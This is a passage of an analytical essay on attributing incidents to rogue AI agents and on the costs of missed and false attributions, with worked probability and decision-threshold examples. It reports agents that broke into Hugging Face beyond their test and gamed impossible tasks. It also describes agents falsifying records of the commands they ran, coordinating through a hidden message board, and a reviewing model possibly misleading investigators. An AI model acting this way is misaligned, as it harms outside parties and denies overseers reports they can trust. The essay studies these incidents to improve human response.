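The longer an AI-caused incident passes for an ordinary one, the more time the agent also has to damage the evidence that could reveal the mistake. The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work, and many looked for ways to falsify those records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had run one command but made it look as though it had run another. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests. But METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster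 that stored the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered them, but can't rule it out.

The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. An investigation of a few agents in late May would have been small enough for people to do themselves.

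### The wrong repair

A company that misunderstands an incident usually still repairs something, and may do it well, but the repair may not address the cause. OpenAI's work on 5 and 6 July would have been a good response to a human intruder. Responders closed the hole, revoked the stolen access and rebuilt the machine. An intruder would have had to start again, and might have moved on to an easier target. But OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of new agents on the same test, and they had the same reason to look for a way out.

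That reason was largely in the test. ExploitGym consists of 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget tends to use that budget to look for ways to cheat. Those 198 tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Repairing the store did not remove any of these tasks from the test.

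Rebuilding the store removed the old messages but not what a new model had learned in training. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI had begun training this highly persistent model on 11 June, while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet through the store. The model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that the model had probed its surroundings for forbidden tools more and more often as training went on, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. OpenAI thinks that training also made the model more likely to come up with the idea of an improvised message board.

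A developer that overlooks an agent's misbehaviour during training may go on rewarding that behaviour and build it into the next model. Overlooking a fault or a burglar has no equivalent effect. For example, a company that mistakes a misdirected backup job for something else doesn't reinforce the fault.

If the team at Alibaba had accepted the first diagnosis, it would have adjusted the firewall or looked for an intruder while training continued as before. After tracing the traffic to the agent, the team tightened restrictions and wrote training examples in which an agent is tempted to violate security but acts safely.

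Hugging Face repaired its systems correctly even though its list of suspects was wrong. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, cancelled the stolen login details and rebuilt the affected machines, which were the right steps whoever the attacker was. The mistake had a greater effect on its advice to others. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face recommended that companies keep a capable model on their own hardware. That advice is useful to anyone who expects more attacks by criminals, but a reader of the announcement would not have learned that AI developers needed to contain their tests better, and the police had a report of a crime that no person had ordered.

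The freight company could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it wrongly blames a human intruder, still its most likely suspect. It buys a better malware scanner, and the manifest agent keeps reading customer records every night. The next time the agent can't open a file, it may send the database somewhere else. The agent's developer hears nothing, so other companies that use the same model don't know they are exposed to the same behaviour. If the freight company considers only its own losses, it will probably underestimate the harm of a miss, because it would bear the losses from its own second leak but not from leaks at those other companies.

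### The lost warning

Mistaking an AI-caused incident for an ordinary one may do the most harm to people who have no connection to it, because they lose a warning that would help protect them from a worse one. Those who hope that a failed takeover attempt could serve as a warning shot assume that early rogue systems will be clumsier than later ones, so some of their attempts will fail while people can still recover. A failed attempt would give engineers a real case to study and governments a reason to accept measures they would otherwise refuse, such as slower development or compulsory inspections.

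For this to happen, somebody has to notice the attempt, attribute it to AI, and respond in a useful way:

chance that a warning works = chance that someone notices × chance that they attribute it to AI × chance that they respond usefully

Each chance after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. With invented values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the warning works one time in ten. A missed attribution reduces the second chance to zero, so the overall chance that the warning works is also zero.

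Critics of the hope that a recognised incident would serve as a warning mostly doubt that people would act on it. They expect little more than the indifference that *Will there be warning shots?* complains of, even after an attempt that everyone recognised. If they are right, missing an incident does less harm than it seems to, because the warning would have achieved little. But a miss would still do harm by leaving the AI with its access and leading people to fix the wrong problem.

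People can usually find a less troubling description of an incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists some for that case: OpenAI botched its test environment; an AI helped to investigate the attack, so AI won a victory for security; or models have cheated on tests for years, and this was more of the same. Each has some truth in it, but the essay argues that they all miss the point, which is that a misaligned AI went rogue, even if in some sense it was only trying to do its assigned task. A series of incidents that everyone survives might also persuade people that such incidents are survivable. Even an energetic response can be too narrow, if developers contain their tests more securely and change nothing else.

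The ROME case offers some support for the critics, since a correct attribution is of little use as a warning if hardly anyone hears about it. The team identified the agent and published its findings, but in a few paragraphs halfway through a technical paper about training software. The wider press reported them only in March 2026, more than two months later.

The Hugging Face break-in is a better test of the last term, because the evidence about who acted was strong and OpenAI, the company responsible, admitted it. OpenAI reacted quickly once it knew. It disclosed the incident on 21 July, had shut down nearly all work involving the model's family by 23 July, and stopped training the model on 25 July. It also invited METR in during its own investigation.

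Politicians took longer to respond. In September, Senator Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he cited recent warnings about existential risk from AI in support of the inquiry. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate demands for information from Republicans and Democrats. On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. It isn't asking for damages, but wants a court order forbidding the company and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

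The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, suggested that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

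The incident did draw a response, but the firmest action came from OpenAI itself and concerned its own models and test systems. The senators were divided over the harder step of slowing down, the kind of step that proponents of the warning-shot argument hope for. By the end of September, the inquiry, the hearing and the lawsuit had put pressure on OpenAI, but none of them had placed a new limit on any developer.

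The attribution clearly affected what people argued about. Between 16 and 21 July, the public explanation changed from an unknown attacker using AI to OpenAI's own agents acting without orders. The first explanation led to advice on how companies should defend themselves against criminals. The second led to questions about what AI developers owe to the people their systems harm, and whether development should slow down. OpenAI's fame and the detail in its disclosure may also have affected the debate, but people are unlikely to have asked OpenAI those questions about a break-in blamed on an unknown criminal.

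The July attack is an imperfect guide to how people would respond to a takeover attempt. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody found evidence that they wanted lasting control. A deliberate attempt to seize power might frighten people into doing much more, if someone recognised it.

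## What is lost when AI is blamed wrongly

In July 2026 Hugging Face saw AI agents at work and wrongly assumed that a criminal was directing them. In November many Americans made the opposite mistake after several large services failed within a week. A cabinet secretary offered a theory on television that AI was responsible, and headlines reported the theory as "rogue AI". Nobody has found an undirected AI agent behind any of the failures.

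### What failed, and what people knew each day

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists seven organisations whose systems failed. It dates the first failure, at Microsoft, to 11 November, while Microsoft (2026) gives 12 November.

| November 2026 | What failed | What came out about causes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft 365 (email, Teams and other services) | No full account yet |
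| 13 | Air traffic network; all US departures stopped for over four hours | Network recovered once engineers blocked traffic from two sites |
| 14 | | Transportation secretary blamed a contractor's error or faulty equipment |
| 15 | | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a flood of data and no sign of a cyberattack |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase payments; United Airlines departures | Microsoft reported a hidden defect dating from July; Chase blamed a software bug |
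| 17 | Apple services; Marriott sign-ins; a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Apple blamed an internal update; the intelligence chief blamed security patching at the NSA |
| 18 | | FBI told Congress it had no indication of malicious activity |
| 30 | | The FAA's contractor reported incompatible routers |

Microsoft's failure happened only because several conditions coincided. Its report describes a Windows defect that affected only the configuration used by its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The gateways could normally have handled that load, but the defect made them stop responding.

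The FAA's failure is better documented because several parties have argued about it in public. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractor L3Harris found that two types of router could not work together and that moving one circuit from copper to fibre had made the conflict worse. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised old equipment at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it says the stop did not directly cause all of them.

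L3Harris wants new software from the router's manufacturer. The manufacturer replies that the device worked as the installer had configured it, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, faults L3Harris for finding the problem too slowly. Each would benefit from a different conclusion, yet all three trace the problem to the same equipment. Their agreement makes the router explanation much more credible than a statement from any one company would.

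### The secretary's remark

On the evening of 16 November, the Fox News host Sean Hannity asked Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, whether people were right to be suspicious of AI. According to *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026), Mullin replied that he had asked "one guy in the tech industry" what could be causing the outages. The man said he believed it was "the SI", short for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. "That kind of makes sense to me," Mullin added.

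The unnamed man's theory was that people install programs that write and repair code, and that each automatic repair upsets something else in older systems. If a company installs such a tool and its repairs break things, that is an ordinary software fault. Much of the false attribution to rogue AI happened when the theory was retold. Neal (2026), in *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*, wrote that Mullin suspected "a rogue artificial intelligence platform". The headline of *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI", although Lichtenberg observes in the article that Mullin's description sounds more like the companies' explanations than like a rogue superintelligence.

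In the same interview, Mullin said "with 98% certainty" that this was not a cyberattack, and he repeated the figure over the next two days. The figure did not contradict the AI theory, because an AI agent acting without direction is not a foreign hacker. Viewers heard no similar estimate for that theory, only a stranger's hunch.

By that evening Mullin had good reason not to share the hunch. Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, had reported the FAA's initial findings two days earlier. The FAA had since published its own account, Microsoft had traced its outage to July, and Chase had found a bug. None of these investigations was complete, so Mullin could fairly have said that nobody had found that an AI agent was involved and that investigators were still looking for root causes.

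Suspicion of AI was easier to defend on the night of 13 November, because the FAA had begun a nationwide rollout of an AI tool for routing aircraft only days earlier. Tangermann calls the timing highly suspicious. It does deserve a check, but Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, explains that L3Harris had also been installing a new router at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, so timing alone could not show which change was at fault. The network stabilised once El Dorado and a radar site in Texas were cut off, which one would expect if the flood began at those sites but not if the routing tool was overloading the system.

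Some people still doubt the official explanations, including Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. He told Lichtenberg he doubted that the companies were being fully candid or that anyone had fully investigated the incidents. He was right that the investigation was incomplete on 17 November. That is a reason to keep rogue AI as a possible explanation with a low probability, but Marcus offered no evidence that would raise that probability.

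### "AI was involved" and "AI did it"

AI did play a part in at least one of the outages. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to "come back up" after this patching. Without the AI, the NSA's network might not have gone down that day.

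*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) ran under a headline that AI had "caused the massive outages", but according to the article, people installing security updates had overwhelmed their own systems. These two explanations call for different repairs, even though both mention AI.

| AI's part in the outage | Who took the system down | What would prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
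| AI finds a flaw and staff rush to patch it | The staff | Test patches and install them in stages |
| AI writes faulty code that staff release | The staff, using a faulty tool's work | Better review of code |
| An agent changes a live system without direction | The agent | Restrict or stop the agent |

Only the last row describes a rogue AI incident. An agency that searched for a rogue AI after an outage like the one in the first row would find none and keep rushing its patches.

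The patching explanation has also been applied too widely. *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner saying that the evidence so far pointed towards legitimate efforts to secure systems. That fits the NSA's case well. The FAA's contractor was replacing copper wire, which has nothing to do with flaws that AI found. Microsoft's defect came from a network fix. The company has not said what the fix was for, and it denies that AI or agents caused the outage. An FBI official traced Chase's trouble to a software release that morning, but nobody has said publicly what the release was for. The NSA's is the only one of the seven failures that a named official has tied to flaws that AI found.

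### Whether a cluster is evidence

Seven failures in a week impressed many people more than any one of them did. A cluster can be evidence of a common cause, but only if it would be surprising without one.

*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a website where people report service problems. Americans filed nearly 6 million reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Both figures can be right because the number of reports reflects how many people noticed a problem, and one failure at Microsoft can produce an enormous number of reports.

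If failures are independent and average m a week, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Five major outages in 30 days is about 1.17 a week. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives an 11 per cent chance of three or more in any one week, so about six weeks a year would have that many even if none of the outages were connected.

The list of seven is longer because it includes smaller failures, such as the sign-in trouble at Marriott. As an invented example, suppose 500 organisations are prominent enough for a failure to reach such a list, and each has one every two years. That would average nearly five failures a week, and if they were independent, about one week in five would have seven or more. Real failures cluster more than this because organisations share suppliers and busy periods, and because a failure at one can overload another.

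Public attention also affects which failures people count. In a normal week, reporters might mention one of those five failures. After a nationwide ground stop they look for more, and readers who would have ignored a hotel's broken website see it as the next in a series. The reported count can rise fivefold even if the number of failures stays the same. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer whom Walker quotes, remarks that "no one notices when things go right". People also picked the week after seeing what happened in it, which makes any pattern look more remarkable than it is.

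Even a real cluster would mostly favour dull explanations. In this invented example, a week like that one has a probability of 0.2 if the failures are unconnected and 0.8 if they share any common cause:

| Explanation | Before the cluster | After the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 88.9% | 67% |
| Hurried patching everywhere | 10% | 30% |
| A coordinated human attack | 1% | 3% |
| One rogue AI in all the systems | 0.1% | 0.3% |

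The cluster of failures triples the probability of rogue AI, but only to 0.3 per cent, because it raises the probability of other shared causes just as much. Most of that increase disappears once investigators find a separate cause for each failure, such as a July defect in one case and a pair of routers in another. Real evidence of a common intruder would be traces shared between the failures, like the stolen logins and storage account that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The FBI was involved in the investigations from the first day and has reported no such traces.

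The failures were unconnected, but on 24 November news broke that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system. A person who had dismissed the whole month as coincidence could have overlooked the breach as easily as a person looking for a superintelligence.

### Panic buying

Shoppers responded to the outages by stocking up. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* describes surging sales of generators and canned goods at Costco and Walmart. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that generators sold out on Costco's website and that a securities analyst partly blamed "apocalyptic concerns" on social media.

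The AI theory does not deserve all the blame for this. Bloomberg's report on the panic buying came out on 17 November, the day after Mullin's interview, so the buying had probably begun before the interview. A rumour of a global blackout on the 17th was already circulating. Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, traces it to a routine emergency alert test scheduled for that day and to anonymous accounts that urged people to move their money into cryptocurrency. One popular video named an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown and "an AI takeover" as possibilities. Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, reports research finding that suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts, so the number of posts is a poor measure of how many people were frightened.

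Mullin's remark made it harder to calm people who were alarmed. PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout* (2026) cites him as the official assuring Americans that they did not need to stockpile. Matishak (2026) judges in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Mullin and Duffy had undercut the administration's reassurances by offering different explanations for the ground stop.

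### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Wrongly blaming AI could do more lasting harm by making people ignore the next warning. Watford (2026), in *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories*, reports that some emergency managers fear this. Researchers have studied this "cry-wolf effect" mostly in weather warnings, with conflicting results.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 by the local false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. However, the study did not observe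 whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did not and the roads froze. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied between groups how often its advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Low rates presumably did so because an aid that rarely gives a false alarm also misses some freezing nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

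Other researchers have found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the warnings were more accurate. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of the Carolinas threatened by two hurricanes in one summer, and found that a needless evacuation for the first had little influence on decisions about the second. But Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, even though their impressions of the false alarm ratio did not match the real one.

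Surveys depend on what people say they did, and Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures don't show why people died, so neither is conclusive. Together, they suggest that a long run of false alarms probably does harm and that a single one probably does little harm.

That is mildly reassuring about November 2026, but AI warnings differ from tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so it is worth doing even if three warnings in four are false. Suspending a widely used AI system or slowing AI development is far more disruptive, so people will reasonably want those warnings to be right more often. Also, everyone accepts that tornadoes exist, but many people still doubt that an AI could go rogue in a dangerous way, and they may take a false alarm as evidence that it couldn't.

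Claims that an AI caused an incident also differ from tornado warnings in who makes them and how quickly they are checked. Tornado warnings come from one agency with fixed criteria, and everybody knows within the hour whether a tornado came. Anyone can blame an AI, and it may take weeks to find out whether they were right. Most people who heard about "the SI" on 16 November probably never heard about the routers on the 30th, so they may go on believing the claim instead of losing trust in it.

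LeClerc and Joslyn's result about probabilities is probably the one that applies best to AI incidents. An official who says there is perhaps a 1 in 100 chance that rogue AI caused an incident has not given a false alarm if the cause turns out to be a faulty router.

Officials who confidently rule out AI on the first day, and are wrong, can also be believed less the next time. In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger and colleagues found that people who think a tornado warning system is inaccurate trust the agency behind it less, and that both false alarms and missed tornadoes contribute to that impression.

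### The other costs

The freight company's engineer has a 35 per cent probability of rogue AI and 62 per cent of a human intruder. Suppose the company announces internally that its agent did it, and stops investigating. If that is wrong, there is a 96 per cent chance that an intruder sent the data, because the second clue has nearly ruled out a fault. Here is what the mistake might cost, with invented prices:

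| Component | Freight company | Equivalent in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a useful system | $105,000 for clerks to do the agent's work for 21 days | Switching off the FAA's new routing tool |
| Leaving the real cause in place | $384,000, from a 96% chance that an intruder steals a further $400,000 | Routers that keep flooding the network |
| Accusing the wrong party | $50,000 for a dispute with the agent's developer | Punishing an AI company for a contractor's work |
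| Alarming the public | Nothing, if the company keeps quiet | Hoarding |
| Losing credibility | Hard to price | Less attention to the next warning |

The first three costs add up to $539,000. Over 70 per cent of that comes from the intruder who still has the password, because the company stops looking for other suspects once it blames the agent. If the company suspends the agent but also changes its passwords and keeps investigating, the total falls to about $155,000.

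The FAA's stop would have lasted longer if engineers had wrongly blamed the AI routing tool and spent the first hours dismantling it. Duffy complained that the stop would have been shorter if L3Harris had found the source sooner. The engineers also had a precedent. An official inquiry traced a 2009 outage, which delayed 820 flights, to a router that a technician at Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

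Blaming AI can also excuse people who were careless, and an AI is a convenient scapegoat for almost everybody involved. If "the SI" had remained the accepted explanation for the ground stop, Congress would have had less reason to ask why the monitoring was slow, or why the FAA still depended on equipment that a burst of messages could disrupt. The academics whom Kitson quotes complain of low spending on maintenance and cuts to the staff who understand old systems. Switching off an AI would not fix those problems. Humans can be scapegoats too. Duffy blamed the contractor or its equipment within a day, before anyone had established the root cause, and was lucky that later findings broadly agreed.

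A wrong accusation may also provoke retaliation. If officials had concluded that an AI agent grounded the country's aircraft, they would have wanted to know whose it was. Matishak reports that politicians of both parties already feared that foreign adversaries were secretly behind the outages. Naming a foreign laboratory's agent could have led to sanctions or a counterattack against innocent people, and the other side would have had no reason to treat the accusation as a mistake. A domestic developer would have faced smaller dangers, such as cancelled contracts or an order to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

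People who warn about AI can lose credibility when someone else wrongly blames it for an incident. The Daily Beast ran its report on Mullin under the line "Let's blame the bots", and the same joke would work equally well against someone with better evidence. Marcus took more of a risk by treating the interview as a turning point, in a post saying that AI appeared to be "partly responsible" for melting infrastructure. "Partly" is fair for the NSA's outage but not for the ground stop, which was one reason Marcus was stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours.

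### A false alarm as a drill

Some would reply that false alarms are useful practice. If a dangerous AI incident is coming, they would say, it is better to have rehearsed, even if that wastes a few generators.

This argument has some merit. A freight company that wrongly suspends its agent might discover that nobody knows who can revoke the agent's passwords, or that the clerks have forgotten how to reconcile a manifest by hand. It is better to learn that before a real emergency. The tornado research also gives the argument some support, since people seem to forgive an occasional false alarm.

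But practice helps only if people rehearse what they will need to do. The shoppers who bought canned food in November and the agencies that spent the week denying rumours learned nothing about containing an AI agent. The useful changes that followed, such as L3Harris's promise of better monitoring and Mullin's plan to ask companies to announce large updates in advance, were responses to the outages and did not depend on anyone blaming AI.

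A company can also run a drill without accusing anybody. It can cut off its agent on a quiet afternoon, when no intruder is in the network, time how long that takes and then switch the agent back on. The case for tolerating false alarms is therefore strongest for precautions that are private, easy to reverse and compatible with further investigation. It is much weaker for public accusations, which are hard to withdraw and frighten people who have no response to practise.

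## Choosing how much evidence each response requires

After two clues, the freight company's engineer puts the probability of rogue AI at 35 per cent. Whether that is high enough depends on the response the company is considering. Each response has an evidence threshold, the posterior probability above which it is worth its risks. The company sets this threshold by comparing the harm of responding when rogue AI was not the cause with the harm of failing to respond when it was.

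### The formula

Call the posterior p. Let F be the cost of acting wrongly, meaning how much worse off the company is for having acted if the cause was ordinary. Let M be the cost of wrongly not acting, meaning how much worse off it is for having held back if a rogue AI was responsible. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

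p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If failing to act is nine times as bad as acting needlessly, it is 10 per cent. Only the ratio matters, so a company that can't put a dollar figure on either mistake can still use the formula if it can judge that one is about ten times as bad as the other.

In terms of odds, the company should act when the posterior odds exceed F/M. Because the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, this is the same as requiring that

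likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − prior) / prior

The engineer can work out how much evidence each response requires before looking at any evidence, which makes it harder to lower the requirement afterwards to suit a favourite explanation.

The two rules from the cyberattack literature are special cases. In Baliga and colleagues' model of retaliation, F is 1 − y and M is y, so the threshold is 1 − y. In the blame game, F is C − n, the extra loss from making a useless accusation instead of staying silent, and M is g + n.

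### Isolating the server and accusing the agent

One unit of cost is $5,000, which is what the company pays clerks to do the agent's work for a day. Cutting off the server and its agent for a day costs 1 unit if the agent had nothing to do with the transfer. Leaving a rogue agent connected for that day would cost 50 units in further leaks. A false public accusation would cost 20 units in legal fees and lost customers. Keeping quiet about an agent that had gone rogue would cost only 5 units, because the company can still warn the agent's developer privately.

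| | Isolate the server | Accuse the agent publicly |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of acting wrongly | 1 | 20 |
| M, cost of wrongly not acting | 50 | 5 |
| Threshold | 2% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 4 | 796 |
| Likelihood ratio after clue one | 9 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio after both clues | 109 | 109 |

The engineer should isolate the server as soon as the timing match turns up, even though the probability of rogue AI is then only 4.5 per cent. The company should not accuse the agent publicly even after the second clue. A public accusation would need further evidence that is about seven times more probable under rogue AI than under the remaining ordinary explanations.

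Most of the 796 comes from the base rate. The costs account for a factor of 4, and the rarity of rogue agents accounts for the other 199. The same two responses therefore need very different amounts of evidence in the three places compared earlier:

| | Prior | Ratio needed to isolate | Ratio needed to accuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a few agents | 0.05% | 40 | about 8,000 |
| Security firm's clients | 0.5% | 4 | 796 |
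| Cluster that trains agents | 17% | 0.1 | 20 |

At the bank, the timing match alone would not justify isolating the server, but the two clues together would. At the training cluster, the required ratio is below 1, so the staff should isolate before looking for clues.

### How courts set the bar

Courts make a similar trade-off. In most civil cases, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, a threshold of 50 per cent. This threshold makes sense if wrongly ordering a defendant to pay is about as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If, as his ratio suggests, F is ten times M, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, although judges generally refuse to give juries a number. Police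 can search a house on much weaker evidence than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a needless search does less harm than a wrongful conviction.

Courts are also reluctant to rely on base rates alone. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, but no court would order that person to pay on the basis of those figures alone.

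The same reluctance makes sense for public accusations. At the training cluster, the engineer's two clues would bring the probability of rogue AI to 96 per cent, largely because rogue agents are common there. That is ample reason to stop an agent. Before naming it publicly, the staff should want evidence about that agent in particular, such as its own log of the transfer, because the base rate applies equally to every other agent in the building.

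### How wrong the costs can be

All these costs are guesses, so it helps to know how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. After the first clue, the case for isolating the server is fairly weak. If a day's isolation cost $12,000 instead of $5,000, the company would do better to leave the server connected. After the second clue, isolation remains worthwhile until it costs about $137,000 a day. The decision not to accuse is also robust, because M would have to rise from 5 units to about 37 before an accusation made sense at 35 per cent.

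The probability is uncertain too. It fell to 28 per cent when the engineer reserved 1 per cent for an unlisted cause, and to 13 per cent on the assumption that one intruder in six works through the agent. All of these figures are well above the 2 per cent threshold for isolating the server and well below the 80 per cent threshold for making an accusation, so the engineer can make both decisions without settling which figure is right.

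The case for a longer suspension is less clear. Suspending the agent for three weeks while the investigation continues would cost $155,000 if rogue AI was not to blame, including the clerks and a dispute with the developer. If leaving a rogue agent running for those weeks would cost $400,000, the threshold is 155/555, or 28 per cent. The engineer's estimate of 35 per cent is just above the threshold and the estimate with the reserve is about equal to it, so more evidence would be most valuable for this decision. If the company blamed the agent and stopped investigating, a mistake would cost $539,000, mostly because the intruder would still be at large, and the threshold would be 57 per cent.

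The reason for the 13 per cent figure favours suspension, even though the figure itself appears to count against it. If some intruders work through the agent, the probability that the agent was involved, with or without a person behind it, rises to about 80 per cent. Suspending it would stop a hijacker as well as a rogue agent. The formula compares rogue AI with all other explanations combined, which is too crude when a response also works against some of them. The engineer should then add up the harm from each response under every explanation, weighted by probability, and choose the response with the least expected harm.

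### Waiting for more evidence

The company can also put off a decision and look for more evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop looking during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to test munitions without using up more of them than necessary. In Wald's sequential test, the investigator multiplies the likelihood ratios together as the evidence comes in. If the product rises to an upper bound A, the investigator accepts one explanation, here rogue AI. If it falls to a lower bound B, the investigator accepts the other. Between the bounds, the investigator keeps collecting. The bounds are approximately

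A = (1 − α) / β′ and B = α′ / (1 − β′)

where α and α′ both stand for the chance of a missed attribution that the investigator will tolerate, and β′ stands for the tolerable chance of a false one. In words, A is the chance of recognising a rogue AI divided by the chance of wrongly blaming one, and B is the chance of missing a rogue AI divided by the chance of correctly ruling one out. An investigator who will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of a miss and a 1 per cent chance of a false attribution should set A at 95 and B at about 0.05. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations, no test with the same error rates needs fewer of them on average.

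The engineer can take the two bounds from the thresholds for accusing the agent, 80 per cent, and for isolating the server, 2 per cent. Starting from 35 per cent, new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 7.3 would raise the probability to the first threshold. A ratio of about 1/27 would lower it to the second, where the company can reconnect the server. To get that evidence, the engineer copies the server onto an isolated network and reruns the agent on the same night's manifests. Suppose an agent that sent the data would try again in 30 per cent of reruns, and one that did not would try in 5 per cent. Each attempted upload then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and each clean run has a ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74.

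| Results of the reruns | Probability of rogue AI |
|---|---|
| None yet | 35% |
| One upload | 77% |
| Two uploads | 95% |
| Five clean runs | 11% |
| Eleven clean runs | 1.9% |

Uploads in two consecutive runs would be enough to accuse the agent, but clearing it takes eleven clean runs, because even an agent that was responsible would upload nothing in most runs. The clean runs are also less independent than the calculation requires. If the copy lacks whatever triggered the original upload, such as a web page that has since changed, the eleventh clean run adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

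The engineer has time to run these tests because the server is already offline. Suppose instead that, after the first clue, the engineer could leave the server connected until the internet provider's records arrived and settled the question. Waiting would avoid a needless day of isolation if the cause was ordinary, but some of the 50 units of damage would happen in the meantime if an agent was responsible. At a 4.5 per cent probability that an agent was responsible, the expected saving from waiting is 0.95 units, so waiting is better only if less than about 42 per cent of the damage would happen before the records came. At 35 per cent, the limit is about 4 per cent of the damage.

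The engineer might reasonably wait after the first clue of a slow leak, but agents can do most of their damage very quickly. Those that attacked Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts takes account of this speed by having staff pause the activity if the evidence is still unclear after 30 minutes.

### When responses exclude one another

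Governments may face a harder choice, in which the right response to one suspect rules out the right response to another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Players acted as senior US national security officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

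In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation.

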